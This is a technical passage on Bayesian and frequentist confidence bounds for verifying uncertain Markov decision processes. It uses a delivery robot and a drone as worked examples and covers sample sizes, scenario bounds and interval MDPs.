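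Let x_H and x_L be the probabilities that a delivery succeeds in heavy and in light traffic. The worst-case success probability is the lower of the two. Switching traffic between attempts, or mixing the two at random, cannot lower it further, because the success probability is then a weighted average of x_H and x_L. The feasible set therefore consists of the parameter values where both x_H and x_L are at least 0.9. With a time limit, the worst policy may have to keep track of the attempts left.

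The posterior of x_H is still Beta(49, 3), which gives a confidence of 0.896. With a uniform prior, the posterior of x_L is Beta(31, 1), and the confidence that x_L is at least 0.9 is 1 − 0.9³¹ = 0.962. The two posteriors are independent and the feasible set is a box in x_H and x_L, so this time it is correct to multiply:

C = 0.896 × 0.962 = 0.862.

An engineer who analysed the two kinds of traffic separately and reported the lower confidence would say 0.896. Both calculations are right, but they answer different questions:

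P(x_H ≥ 0.9 and x_L ≥ 0.9 | D) = 0.862

min{P(x_H ≥ 0.9 | D), P(x_L ≥ 0.9 | D)} = 0.896

The posterior probability that the robot is safe enough for all environment choices at once is 0.862. For each environment choice taken separately, the posterior probability that the robot is safe enough is at least 0.896. The difference of 0.034 is the posterior probability that the robot is safe enough in heavy traffic but not in light traffic. The separate analysis misses this case because it uses heavy traffic as the worst choice for every parameter value, yet light traffic is the worse of the two in about 24% of the posterior, despite its clean record.

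The figure is 0.862 if an opponent who knows the robot's true parameters picks the traffic, and 0.896 if the opponent has only the engineers' evidence. In neither case can the opponent set the probabilities, as the adversary in an interval MDP can. A robot that will meet both kinds of traffic has to be safe enough in both, so 0.862 is the right figure for it, even though real pedestrians know nothing about its parameters. The higher figure would be enough for a robot that only ever works in one kind of traffic, provided nobody used extra knowledge of the robot to pick which.

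The gap grows with the number of choices. With ten kinds of traffic, each with a record of 30 goals and no crashes, the lowest separate confidence would be 0.962, but the confidence that all ten are safe enough would be only 0.68. Shared parameters reduce the gap, and it disappears if the success probability is the same in every kind of traffic. If the engineers don't know how the parameters are related, they can add up the probabilities that each kind of traffic is not safe enough. For the robot's two kinds of traffic, this gives a confidence of at least 1 − (0.104 + 0.038) = 0.858.

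### "At most" properties need a maximum

When a requirement says that something bad happens with *at most* a given probability, the worst policy is the one that makes it most likely. *Bayes-Adaptive Planning for Data-Efficient Verification of Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (Wijesuriya and Abate, 2019) therefore takes the lowest probability over policies when the requirement uses ≥ or >, and the highest when it uses ≤ or <. The 2017 definition by Polgreen and colleagues uses the lowest probability for every comparison.

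Read literally, that definition would accept an "at most" property if even one policy satisfied it. The robot's requirement could equally be written P≤0.1 [true U crash], meaning that it crashes with probability at most 0.1, since every delivery ends in a goal or a crash unless the robot retries forever. With the minimum crash probability over policies, this version holds if the robot is safe enough in at least one kind of traffic, and the confidence is 1 − 0.104 × 0.038 = 0.996. Rewording the requirement would therefore raise the confidence from 0.862 to 0.996 with the same robot and data, whereas using the maximum keeps it at 0.862.

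This is probably a slip in the definition rather than a different view of safety. It does not affect the paper's experiments, which used an "at least" property.

### Why the choice of actions drops out of the posterior

During testing, someone chose when to send the robot into heavy or light traffic. In the method of Polgreen and colleagues, engineers choose the actions while collecting data, and the verification then treats those same actions as outside anyone's control. Wijesuriya and Abate call this treatment pessimistic and leave other trade-offs to future work. One might worry that the way the engineers chose actions has distorted the posterior.

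To see when it has not, write h_t for everything recorded up to step t, and μ(α | h_t) for the probability that the chooser picks action α after that history. The probability of the whole record is

P(D | θ) = Π_t μ(α_t | h_t) · P_θ(s_t, α_t, s_{t+1}).

The factors μ don't contain θ, so they multiply the likelihood of every parameter value by the same amount and cancel when Bayes' rule scales the posterior to add up to one. This leaves the product of the transition probabilities, which depends on the data only through the transition counts.

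Dimitrakakis (2013), in *Monte-Carlo utility estimates for Bayesian reinforcement learning*, states the general result that the posterior is the same for every policy that could have produced the data, as long as actions depend only on the recorded history and the prior does not depend on the policy. Statisticians call this property ignorability. *Model Criticism for Bayesian Causal Inference* (2016) traces it to work by Rubin in the 1970s and derives the same result for studies in which people receive different treatments.

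The engineers can therefore return to heavy traffic after every success, let an algorithm pick the next test, or stop at the first crash, and the same counts will give the same posterior. A confidence level, however, can depend on the rules for choosing tests and stopping, because it describes how a procedure performs over repeated data sets.

Even with the cancellation, some choices are more informative than others. If nobody had tested the robot in light traffic, the posterior of x_L would still be the uniform prior, the confidence for x_L would be 0.1, and C would be about 0.09.

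### When the chooser sees more than the log

The argument fails if the chooser knows something about the coming outcome that isn't in the log. Suppose a dispatcher watches the corridor on a camera. In light traffic, a cleaning trolley stands behind a blind corner half the time. The robot succeeds with probability 0.99 when the corner is clear and 0.75 when it isn't. The dispatcher sends the robot only when the corner is clear, and the log records only the traffic, the action "send" and the result.

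A robot that set off without regard to the trolley would succeed with probability 0.87, which is below the requirement. The logged runs had the dispatcher's help, which raises the probability of success to 0.99. The probability of 30 successes in a row is 74% with that help and 1.5% without it. From this record, the engineers would compute a confidence of 0.962 that x_L is at least 0.9, and more data from the same dispatcher would push that confidence towards 1.

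If u is the hidden fact, here the position of the trolley, the frequencies in the log approach

Σ_u P(s′ | s, α, u) · P_μ(u | s, α).

The last factor is the probability of u given that the chooser picked α. When the choice depends on u, this differs from the ordinary probability of u in state s, because the action carries information about u. Verification requires the probability of s′ when somebody sets the action from outside, which causal inference writes as P(s′ | s, do(α)). *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) describes this as the distinction between seeing and doing.

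A common correction weights each recorded action based on how often the old policy chose it in that state, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that this is also biased, because the chooser's real probabilities depended on u. Yu (2026) gives an extreme case in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*. A demonstrator sees a hidden bit and always picks the action that matches it. In one possible world the outcome copies the action, and in another it copies the hidden bit. Both worlds produce identical records, so no amount of such data can distinguish them, but they behave differently once someone else sets the action. This matters in practice for controllers trained on human demonstrations, because the human may have seen things that no sensor recorded.

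The engineers can avoid this problem by recording what the dispatcher saw and making it part of the state, or by using a timetable or a coin toss to choose the departures. *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (2023) proves that transition probabilities are the same under any two policies that ignore the hidden variable. The proof requires the hidden variable to be "memoryless", which roughly means that its value at each step depends only on the current state and not on its earlier values. A trolley that stays behind the corner all evening would violate this condition.

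The dispatcher's knowledge of the robot has a different effect from knowledge of the trolley. Suppose the dispatcher has no camera but knows from long experience that the robot does badly in heavy traffic, and so rarely sends it then. μ now depends on θ and no longer cancels, so the rarity of heavy-traffic departures is itself evidence about x_H. If the engineers ignore this evidence, they lose information, but the counts within each kind of traffic remain unbiased.

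The reverse holds for the system's own choices. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) warns that a model can draw false inferences if it treats its own actions as evidence of hidden facts, and concludes that "one cannot learn from one's own actions, but only from their effects".

After deployment, whoever makes the environment's choices may know more than the model records. An MDP's policies can depend only on recorded information, so "safe under every policy" does not cover such a person. For example, someone who watched the camera and wanted a crash could send the robot only when the trolley was there, lowering its success probability to 0.75. To cover this person, the model's state must include whether the trolley is there.

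### Four questions with different answers

Much of the literature calls two readings of a requirement "demonic" and "angelic". For a single parameter value, *Parameter Synthesis for Markov Models* defines satisfaction as demonic if every policy meets the requirement and angelic if at least one does. Two more readings matter for a learned controller, because the engineers may have to commit to one policy before they know θ, or may already have done so.

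The passers-by decide the traffic in the first and last rows of the table, while the engineers can choose it in the middle rows by scheduling deliveries.

| Question | Who chooses, and when | Confidence for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Is every policy safe enough? | An opponent who knows θ makes all the choices | 0.862 |
| Does some policy suited to each parameter value succeed? | The engineers learn θ and then choose | 0.996 |
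| Does one policy serve all parameter values? | The engineers choose without knowing θ | 0.962, always using light traffic |
| Is the learned policy safe enough whatever the environment does? | The policy is already fixed, and an opponent who knows θ makes the other choices | 0.862 |

The figure of 0.996 applies only if the engineers can find out which kind of traffic suits the robot before they schedule it. Badings, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2021), in *Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain Parametric MDPs*, study a case where such advance knowledge is realistic. A drone has to carry a payload across a valley, and the parameters describe the weather, which the operators observe on the day of the flight, before they plan it. If the satisfaction probability is 80%, some flight plan meets the requirement on 80% of days, though it may be a different plan each day. The delivery robot's engineers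 can't observe its parameters before they schedule it, so 0.996 isn't a confidence in anything they can deploy now.

The notation can hide this assumption. In *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs*, policies take the parameter value as an input, so they can prescribe a different action for each value. The paper's definition of angelic satisfaction, "there is a policy such that for all parameter values" the requirement holds, therefore differs from the third question, although the two look alike. The paper shows that for finite models this definition is equivalent to choosing a policy separately for each value. Its algorithm returns such a policy as a polynomial in the parameters and the state, which engineers can use only once they know the parameters.

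If the parameters can't be measured, a single policy has to serve all their possible values. *Parameter-Independent Strategies for pMDPs via POMDPs* (Arming, Bartocci and colleagues, 2018) turns this into a planning problem with a partly hidden state. Each state of the new model pairs a state of the original with a parameter value, which stays fixed during a run and is hidden from the policy. Solving this model gives the policy with the highest average success probability over the parameter distribution. Memoryless policies are not enough to achieve this, because the outcomes of earlier actions give information about the hidden value. For example, a robot that makes many deliveries could start in light traffic and change its schedule if it crashes often.

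For the robot, the best average success probability from a fixed schedule is 31/32 = 0.969, in light traffic. If the engineers could choose the better traffic for each parameter value, the average would be 0.976. This agrees with Dimitrakakis's inequality that the average of the best results for each model is at least as high as the best average result of a single policy.

If a lottery sends a third of the deliveries into heavy traffic, the average success probability falls to 0.960, but the confidence that deliveries succeed with probability at least 0.9 rises from 0.962 to 0.978. The confidence rises because the robot is unlikely to perform badly in both kinds of traffic, so good performance in one can offset bad performance in the other. However, a robot that reaches 0.9 across the mixture may still be unsafe in one kind of traffic.

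Using one policy for all parameter values also means that results for separate regions can't be combined. *Parameter Synthesis for Markov Models* points out that two regions of the parameter space can each have a policy that works throughout the region while their union has none. For example, the robot might be safe enough only in heavy traffic in one region and only in light traffic in the other.

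### Fixing the learned policy

In the table, "every policy" and "the learned policy, whatever the environment does" have the same confidence, because the robot's counts already include its learned policy and only the traffic is left open. If the model also contains actions that the controller could take but doesn't, the two questions have different answers. Suppose the robot has a fast gear that the learned policy never uses, and in that gear it crashes half the time. The requirement that every policy be safe enough would then almost certainly fail, and the engineers would reject the robot because of a gear it never uses.

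They should therefore apply the learned policy π to the model before looking for the worst case. If c is the environment's choice, the new transition probabilities are

P_π(s, c, s′) = Σ_α π(α | s) · P(s, α, c, s′).

This is still an MDP, but its actions are now the environment's choices. The 2017 method applies to it directly, with the minimum taken over the environment's policies alone.

The formula assumes that the environment chooses c without seeing which action the controller has just drawn. Suppose the robot passes a pedestrian on the left or the right with equal probability. A pedestrian who has to guess will block it half the time, but one who waits to see which way it turns can block it every time. To cover a pedestrian who waits, the model needs an extra state between the robot's move and the pedestrian's. If the learned policy is deterministic, the extra state makes no difference,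 because a pedestrian who knows the policy can predict the move anyway.

### Failing "safe under every choice"

A parameter value fails the demonic requirement if even one policy violates it. *Parameter Synthesis for Markov Models* gives an example with two policies and a requirement to reach a target with probability above 0.8. At one parameter value, the first policy reaches the target with probability 0.75 and the second with probability 1, so the model is safe under one choice but not the other.

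For the robot, 1 − C = 0.138 is therefore the posterior probability that it falls short in *at least one* kind of traffic. This figure breaks down as follows:

- 0.100 that it falls short only in heavy traffic
- 0.034 that it falls short only in light traffic
- 0.004 that it falls short in both.

If the robot fails the requirement, there is about a 97% chance that it is still safe enough in one kind of traffic. The engineers might then only need to restrict when it operates, rather than retrain it.

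The same distinction can cause mistakes when negating a formula. In a Markov chain, "not P≥0.9 [ψ]" and "P<0.9 [ψ]" mean the same. In an MDP, "not P≥0.9 [ψ]" means that some policy gives a probability below 0.9, while "P<0.9 [ψ]" means that every policy does. For the robot, the posterior probabilities of these two statements are 0.138 and 0.004. Badings and colleagues get an upper bound on the probability of satisfaction by subtracting a lower bound for the negated requirement from one. That works if "negated" means that the original requirement fails. An engineer who instead replaced ≥ with < and ran the model checker again would get 0.004, and might conclude that the robot meets its requirement with confidence 0.996.

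## How many parameter samples are enough?

The confidence of 0.862 for the robot in two kinds of traffic came from a short calculation, because its feasible set is a box. For most models, engineers have to sample parameter values, check the property at each one and count how many satisfy it. The number of samples they need depends on where the samples come from.

Posterior draws are computed from data already collected, and a computer can produce another million overnight. The extra draws bring the estimate closer to the exact value of C but add no information about the robot.

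Each sampled environment is an observation. If the parameters describe the weather and each day supplies one set of values, a thousand samples take almost three years to collect, and each adds evidence about the weather. The same formulas apply to posterior draws, but having too few draws causes a numerical error that a few more minutes of computing will fix. If we have too few days of data, we remain uncertain about the weather itself and need to observe more days.

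### Posterior draws

Each draw either lies in the feasible set or doesn't, so the number of passes among N independent draws has a binomial distribution with success probability C. The share of passes has a standard error of

√(C(1 − C)/N).

For the robot in heavy traffic, C is 0.896, and 10,000 draws give a standard error of 0.003. Halving the standard error takes four times as many draws.

The standard error is a typical size of error, not a limit. Hoeffding's inequality gives a limit that holds whatever C is. The share of passes differs from C by ε or more with probability at most 2e^(−2Nε²), so an error below ε with confidence level 1 − δ requires

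N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

About 26,500 parameter samples are enough to estimate a proportion with an error of 0.01 at a 99% confidence level. Budde and colleagues trace this bound to a 1959 proof by Okamoto.

Hoeffding's inequality requires more draws than necessary. The Clopper–Pearson interval is computed directly from the binomial distribution and contains every value of C under which the observed count would not be too unlikely. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that this interval always lies inside Hoeffding's. In the worst case, when C is one half, the Clopper–Pearson interval needs about 16,700 draws for the same error of 0.01. For the robot, where C is 0.896, about 6,300 are enough.

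Meggendorfer and colleagues compared several such intervals and found that Clopper–Pearson is narrowest when the probability is close to 0 or 1, which is where we hope C lies for a good controller. They also warn that some popular intervals, such as the uncorrected Wilson score, reach the stated confidence level only on average over all possible probabilities.

With 26,500 draws, the engineers can be 99% confident that their estimate is within 0.01 of C. This 99% is a third probability, separate from C and the required 0.9, and it accounts only for the randomness of the draws.

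This numerical error is usually the engineers' smallest concern. If one of the robot's 48 successful deliveries had ended in a crash, C would have been 0.764 instead of 0.896. That change is about thirteen times the numerical error of 0.01, and more draws would not make C less sensitive to the delivery record. More draws help only when C is close to an acceptance threshold. Suppose a company accepts robots with C of at least 0.9. Showing that 0.896 falls short takes about 40,000 draws at a 99% confidence level. A computer can do that quickly, but a decision that depends on the third decimal of C is a sign that the engineers need more deliveries.

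### Dependent draws

All these figures assume independent draws, which are available when the posterior is a Dirichlet distribution. Markov chain Monte Carlo produces correlated draws, because it moves in small steps and repeats the previous draw whenever it rejects a proposed step. A thousand successive draws may therefore cover only a small part of the posterior and contain as little information as a few independent ones.

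*Probabilistic verification of partially observable dynamical systems* gives a sample size for this case. The task is to decide whether the posterior probability of a property is above r + ε or below r − ε, with probability of error at most δ. This takes

N ≥ ln(1/δ) / (γε²)

draws, where γ is the spectral gap of the sampler, a number that is small when the sampler forgets its past slowly. The formula comes from *Hypothesis testing for Markov chain Monte Carlo* (Gyori and Paulin, 2014), which adapts Hoeffding's inequality to dependent draws.

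The 2014 verification paper applied the formula to a model of a cell signalling pathway with four unknown reaction rates. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the test needed 746,000 draws on average, whereas Hoeffding's inequality would have required about 920 independent draws. The ratio implies a spectral gap of roughly 0.0025.

A sequential version of the test, which stops once the count is far enough from the threshold, needed between 78,000 and 565,000 draws on average, depending on the property. It made no errors in 1,000 independent runs at any of the settings tried, so the bound is probably looser than necessary.

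The sampler also takes time to reach the region where the posterior is high. Gyori and Paulin discard the first 30/γ draws, which would be about 12,000 here, and the pathway study discarded 50,000. Even so, the fixed-size test took only about 25 minutes on an ordinary computer. Engineers can store the draws and reuse them for other properties, and they need to check each distinct value only once. This saves a lot of work because such samplers typically reject 60% to 90% of their proposals and repeat the current value each time.

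This guarantee is weaker in practice because γ is usually unknown and has to be estimated from the same draws. *Non-asymptotic confidence intervals for MCMC in practice* (2012) describes estimators for γ and notes that, when a sampler converges too slowly for the theory to apply, the estimates tend to be very small and shrink towards zero as the run gets longer. This is a useful warning sign, but it can fail to appear. For example, if the posterior has two separate peaks and the sampler has visited only one, the draws can still look well mixed.

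### Sampled environments

Badings and colleagues study a parametric MDP whose parameters vary at random, such as the drone that crosses a valley in different weather each day. Let u be a set of parameter values, ℙ the distribution it comes from, and I_φ(u) equal to 1 if the MDP with those values satisfies the property φ and 0 otherwise. They define the satisfaction probability as

F = ∫ I_φ(u) dℙ(u).

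If ℙ is a posterior, F is the satisfaction confidence C. For the drone, F is the share of days on which at least one flight plan works. The method doesn't require knowing ℙ, only independent samples from it. It returns a lower bound on F that holds with a chosen confidence level β.

Their Theorem 1 covers the case in which every sample passes because the engineers choose the threshold afterwards. They compute the drone's success probability for each sampled day and set the required probability at the lowest of these values. Then, with confidence level β,

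F ≥ (1 − β)^(1/N).

With ten samples, the bound is 0.794 at 90% confidence and 0.631 at 99%. With a hundred samples, it is 0.977 at 90% confidence and 0.955 at 99%.

Badings and colleagues derive this from scenario optimisation, a theory of making decisions that satisfy sampled constraints, but a short argument gives the same result. We can rank all possible days from best to worst for the drone. A claimed bound η is wrong only if the worst sampled day is in the best fraction η of them. Then all N sampled days are in that fraction, which has probability η^N. Setting this probability equal to 1 − β gives the formula.

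Solving for N gives the corollary on sample size:

N = ln(1 − β) / ln η, rounded up.

Showing with 90% confidence that the drone can meet the threshold on at least 90% of days takes 22 days. Raising the confidence level to 99% takes 44 days, and each further nine (99.9%, 99.99%) adds about 22 more. Showing with 90% confidence that the drone can meet the threshold on at least 99% of days takes 230 days. Raising the required satisfaction probability therefore takes many more days than raising the confidence level.

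The formula assumes that the days are independent, but a calm day often follows another calm day. As with draws from a slow sampler, 44 consecutive days in June therefore contain less information than the formula assumes. June data also provide no information about January weather. Engineers can reduce the dependence by spacing the sampled days over several years, but this makes the data even scarcer.

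The method also requires each day's parameter values, so that a model checker can compute that day's success probability. If the engineers have only a few flights from each day, they need the extension for environments known only from trajectories.

### When some samples fail

Usually somebody fixes the required probability before the sampling starts, and some samples then violate it. Theorem 2 of Badings and colleagues covers this case. If k of N samples violate the property, the lower bound on F is the value of t that solves

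(1 − β)/N = Σ_i C(N, i) · (1 − t)^i · t^(N − i), with i running from 0 to k,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i samples out of N. If all samples violate the property, the bound is 0. For ten samples with two violations, it is 0.388 at a 90% confidence level and 0.282 at 99%.

The bound of 0.388 for eight passes out of ten is lower than necessary when the threshold is fixed in advance. In that case, each sample passes independently with probability F, so the number of passes is binomial. The one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound then comes from the same equation with 1 − β on the left instead of (1 − β)/N. At the 90% confidence level, it is about 0.55 for eight passes out of ten. For ten out of ten, it is 0.794, compared with 0.631 from Theorem 2.

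The factor N comes from the proof by Badings and colleagues, which starts from a theorem about discarding samples. In that theorem, one chooses k before sampling, drops the k worst samples, and sets the threshold at the worst one left. This gives the bound without the factor N. With a fixed threshold, however, k is known only after sampling. Badings and colleagues therefore apply the theorem to every possible k from 0 to N − 1 and allow each of these N statements an error probability of (1 − β)/N, so that the probability that any of them fails is at most 1 − β.

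This precaution is unnecessary with a fixed threshold, because the binomial distribution already accounts for the randomness of k. Theorem 2 at confidence level β is the Clopper–Pearson bound at the higher level 1 − (1 − β)/N. For ten samples, a β of 90% therefore corresponds to a Clopper–Pearson level of 99%. Meggendorfer and colleagues proved the same relation for a similar interval used for single transition probabilities.

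The more cautious bound can happen to hold when the tighter one fails. The ten samples come from an example with one parameter, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. If the fixed threshold is the one used earlier in that example, the true satisfaction probability is 0.505, so the bound of 0.55 is too high, while the bound of 0.388 still holds. Eight or more passes out of ten would have a probability of only about 6%, so this would be one of the occasional failures that a 90% confidence level permits. An engineer who can't accept such failures should set the confidence level to 99% explicitly instead of relying on slack in the formula.

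The factor N also appears in later work. In *Probability-Raising Causality for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes with PAC Guarantees*, Oura and Ito (2025) look for sets of states that make undesired behaviour more likely, and they use the same equation to bound the probability that a given set is such a cause. For a set fixed beforehand, the count is again binomial and the factor only weakens the bound. If someone picks the set because it did well on the samples, the bound needs a correction for the number of candidate sets, which the factor N isn't designed to provide.

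### The drone and the benchmarks

In the drone experiment, 900 random parameters describe how the weather affects the drone in different zones of the valley and how it changes during the day. The MDP has about 10,000 states, and the requirement is to reach the target safely with probability at least 0.9. Badings and colleagues used 5,000 samples for each of three wind distributions. (Their text mentions 1,000 at one point, but only 5,000 fits the reported bounds.)

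When all wind directions were equally likely, the lower bound on the satisfaction probability was 0.911 at 90% confidence and 0.906 at 99.99%. When northward or westward wind was twice as likely as the others, the bound fell to about 0.77.

The bound of 0.911 implies that about 4,640 of the 5,000 samples passed. For that count, the Clopper–Pearson bound would be about 0.923 at 90% confidence and still about 0.913 at 99.99%. The factor N therefore lowers the bound by about one percentage point here, compared with sixteen points for ten samples.

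The experiment generated its weather samples by computer from distributions that Badings and colleagues had chosen, and the whole run took 9.5 minutes on 32 processor cores. Collecting 5,000 real days of weather would take almost 14 years. The experiment is good evidence that the method can handle a model of this size, but it doesn't show whether an operator could obtain enough independent weather data to use it.

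The number of samples needed doesn't depend on the size of the MDP because each sample contributes only one pass or fail, and the equations contain only N, k and β. Badings and colleagues took 25,000 samples for each of nine benchmark instances, which had between 272 and 8.4 million states, and computed lower bounds on the probabilities of satisfaction and violation. At a 90% confidence level, these bounds left between 1.5% and 2.8% of the probability unaccounted for. This gap was widest where the satisfaction probability was close to one half, and it was no wider for the largest model than for one eighty times smaller.

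Sampling therefore scales well with the number of parameters. Badings and colleagues say that dividing the parameter space into boxes can't handle more than tens of parameters, at least with the 2016 version of parameter lifting. But sampling estimates only how much of the distribution satisfies the property, while dividing the space into boxes also shows which parameter values satisfy it. The independence from model size also doesn't carry over to dependent draws, since samplers usually slow down as parameters are added.

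The time to check each sample does depend on the model. Checking 1,000 samples took between 0.12 and 157 seconds on the benchmarks. The number of states is only a rough guide to this time, because the slowest model had about 870,000 states while the one with 8.4 million took 0.17 seconds.

With so many samples, the confidence level is very sensitive to tiny changes in the bound. On one benchmark, reducing the lower bound on the violation probability from 0.733 to 0.7327 raised the confidence level from 97.5% to 99.99%. A confidence level is therefore hard to interpret without its bound.

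### Choosing the threshold after seeing the samples

Theorem 1 gives the higher bound because its threshold depends on the samples. *Robust Verification of Stochastic Systems* (Badings, 2025) points out that engineers who need an answer for a particular threshold therefore can't get one this way.

One benchmark, based on a protocol for sending files over an unreliable channel, requires an expected cost of at most 3, which roughly 30% of the parameter values meet. When Badings and colleagues instead set the limit at the highest cost among 1,000 samples, Theorem 1 guaranteed a satisfaction probability of 0.9954 at a 99% confidence level. Over ten thousand repetitions, that limit was between about 13 and 18, so the guarantee doesn't show that the original requirement of 3 is likely to be met.

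Another mistake is to choose the threshold from the samples and then use a bound meant for a threshold fixed in advance. *ε-Indistinguishability In Moving Target Defense* (2026) describes the same problem in computer security. A candidate chosen because it scores best in the samples has probably benefited from chance, so that score tends to overstate its true quality. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't correct for this because it assumes the choice came before the data.

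Suppose the delivery company has measured its robot's success probability in ten buildings, and its engineers consider two thresholds, the highest that the robot reaches in all ten and the highest that it reaches in eight. The 90% lower bounds on the share of future buildings where the robot meets these thresholds are 0.794 and 0.55, respectively. Each bound is wrong 10% of the time, but the probability that at least one is wrong is about 16%. An engineer who looks at both results and reports the more attractive one therefore can't claim 90% confidence in it. The problem gets worse when there are more thresholds to choose from.

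Because of the factor N, the N bounds in the proof of Theorem 2 hold simultaneously. The theorem therefore remains valid for a threshold chosen after seeing the samples, although Badings and colleagues state it only for a fixed threshold.

The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality bounds the largest gap, over all thresholds, between the share of samples that pass and the true probability of passing. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means*, use it to estimate quantities that depend on a whole distribution, such as quantiles. It requires the same sample size as Hoeffding's inequality, so the 26,500 posterior draws that are enough to estimate C to within 0.01 for one required probability are enough for all of them at once. The engineers can plot C against the required success probability and read off any point without drawing more samples.

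The table compares the three lower bounds at 90% confidence. Only the first two remain valid if the threshold was chosen after seeing the samples.

| Samples | Violations | Theorem 2 | DKW | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 20 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.991 | 0.966 | 0.998 |

DKW gives tighter bounds than Theorem 2 in the first three rows, but its margin is the same at every threshold, so it is larger than necessary when violations are rare. In the last row, Theorem 2 bounds the violation probability at 0.9%, compared with 3.4% for DKW.

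Engineers working with posterior draws can avoid the problem by choosing a threshold with one set of draws, then estimating C from a fresh set with the ordinary binomial bound. When the samples are days of weather or measured buildings, getting a fresh set requires holding back part of the record. Estimating C from only half the record makes the margin of error about 40% wider, so it is usually better to fix the requirement before anyone looks at the data.

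## Can a guarantee be given without a prior?

The satisfaction confidence of 0.896 for the delivery robot rests on a uniform prior. If the engineers can't justify that prior, or an inspector won't accept it, the engineers can instead compute a confidence interval for each transition probability, using a procedure whose intervals contain the true value in a stated share of repeated data sets. Replacing the single estimates with these intervals turns the model into an interval MDP. The lowest success probability that the intervals allow is then a lower bound for the real robot. This bound doesn't depend on a prior, but it still assumes that the model has the right states and transitions.

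### An interval for every transition

Suppose the system has been in some state n times, under the same action, and moved to a particular next state in a share p̂ of them. Let γ be the probability of error that the engineers allow for this one transition. Hoeffding's inequality gives the interval

p̂ ± √(ln(2/γ) / (2n)).

Its width doesn't depend on p̂, so it treats a rare crash like a coin toss. The Wilson interval uses the fact that shares close to 0 or 1 vary less:

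[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n),

where z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability γ/2. It is usually much narrower, but it can miss the true value more often than γ, which the exact Clopper–Pearson interval never does.

The guarantee has to cover all the transitions at once. If there are m transitions and each interval fails with probability at most δ/m, the probability that any interval fails is at most δ. This union bound holds even when the errors are related, as they are for the robot's a, b and r, which must add up to one. Meggendorfer and colleagues describe Hoeffding intervals with this equal split of δ as standard practice.

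The number of observations needed per transition grows slowly as transitions are added, because m appears only inside a logarithm. With 3,000 transitions instead of 3, each needs about 2.4 times as many observations for the same width. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) also gives none of the error allowance to transitions that are certain to happen, which leaves more for the others.

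For the robot's 48 goals, 2 crashes and 50 retries, an overall confidence level of 95% leaves an error of 1.67% for each transition. The Hoeffding margin is then 0.155, which gives

- a between 0.325 and 0.635
- b between 0 and 0.175
- r between 0.345 and 0.655.

### The worst case over the intervals

Robust dynamic programming finds the worst case one state at a time. Let V(s) be the lowest possible probability of success from state s, and 𝒫(s, c) the set of next-state distributions that respect the intervals when the environment makes choice c. Then

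V(s) = min_c min_{μ ∈ 𝒫(s, c)} Σ_{s′} μ(s′) · V(s′),

with V equal to 1 at the goal and 0 after a crash. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2026), in *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, give the version for a controller that is still choosing its actions, which has a maximum in place of the first minimum.

The inner minimum is easy to compute. The algorithm gives every next state the lowest probability in its range, then hands out the remaining probability to the worst states first. For the robot, the low ends of the three ranges add up to 0.67. Of the remaining 0.33, the crash takes 0.175, which brings it to its upper limit, and the retry takes the rest, which brings it to 0.5. The goal stays at 0.325, so

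V = 0.325 + 0.5 · V,

which gives V = 0.65. For a larger model, the algorithm starts with V = 0 everywhere except at the goal and applies the equation repeatedly. Here that produces 0.325, 0.488, 0.569 and so on, rising towards 0.65.

So, with 95% confidence, the robot succeeds in at least 65% of deliveries. If all three true probabilities lie in their ranges, the real robot is one of the systems that the minimum covers, so its success probability is at least 0.65. The bound can be wrong only if at least one range misses its true value, and the probability of such a miss is at most 5%.

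The same argument applies to every property and every policy at once, since the intervals don't depend on either. Engineers can therefore check twenty requirements on one interval MDP, or use it to pick the best policy, without adding to the 5% probability of error. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this to build a shield based on the worst case, which blocks a learning controller's risky actions.

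### From 0.88 to 0.65

The same record gives a much better bound. The requirement depends only on x = a/(a + b), the probability that a finished attempt succeeds. Given that 50 attempts finished, the number of successes has a binomial distribution, and the one-sided Clopper–Pearson lower bound for 48 out of 50 is 0.88. Replacing one part of the interval calculation at a time shows why it gives a weaker bound.

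| Calculation, at an overall 95% confidence level | Lower bound on x |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding intervals for a, b and r | 0.65 |
| Clopper–Pearson intervals for a, b and r | 0.81 |
| Clopper–Pearson, only for the low end of a and the high end of b | 0.84 |
| Clopper–Pearson, directly on the 50 finished attempts | 0.88 |

Most of the loss comes from Hoeffding's inequality, mainly because its upper limit for the crash probability is 0.175, compared with 0.084 from Clopper–Pearson. Wilson intervals would also give 0.81.

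The union bound loosens the lower bound on x by another 0.03. The three intervals have six ends, so each end gets an error probability of 0.83%, but the lower bound uses only two of those ends. Engineers who care only about this requirement can give those two ends 2.5% each, but then they can't check other properties on the same intervals.

The rest of the loss comes from combining the lowest plausible a with the highest plausible b. Each value alone is barely compatible with the data, and the two together are much less compatible. Even if each bound could use the full 5% error probability, which the union bound doesn't allow, combining them would still give only 0.86. An alternative is to bound the total error in a state's estimated distribution instead of bounding each probability separately. For the robot, the usual inequality for this again gives 0.65, and Meggendorfer and colleagues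 report that the method scales poorly with the number of possible next states.

This approach easily handles choices left open to the environment, such as whether the robot meets heavy or light traffic. If the engineers allow a 2.5% chance of error for each kind of traffic, the Clopper–Pearson lower bounds on the probability of success are 0.863 for heavy traffic and 0.884 for light traffic, where the robot had 30 successes and no crashes. The smaller bound, 0.863, holds however the environment chooses.

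### Transitions that nobody has seen

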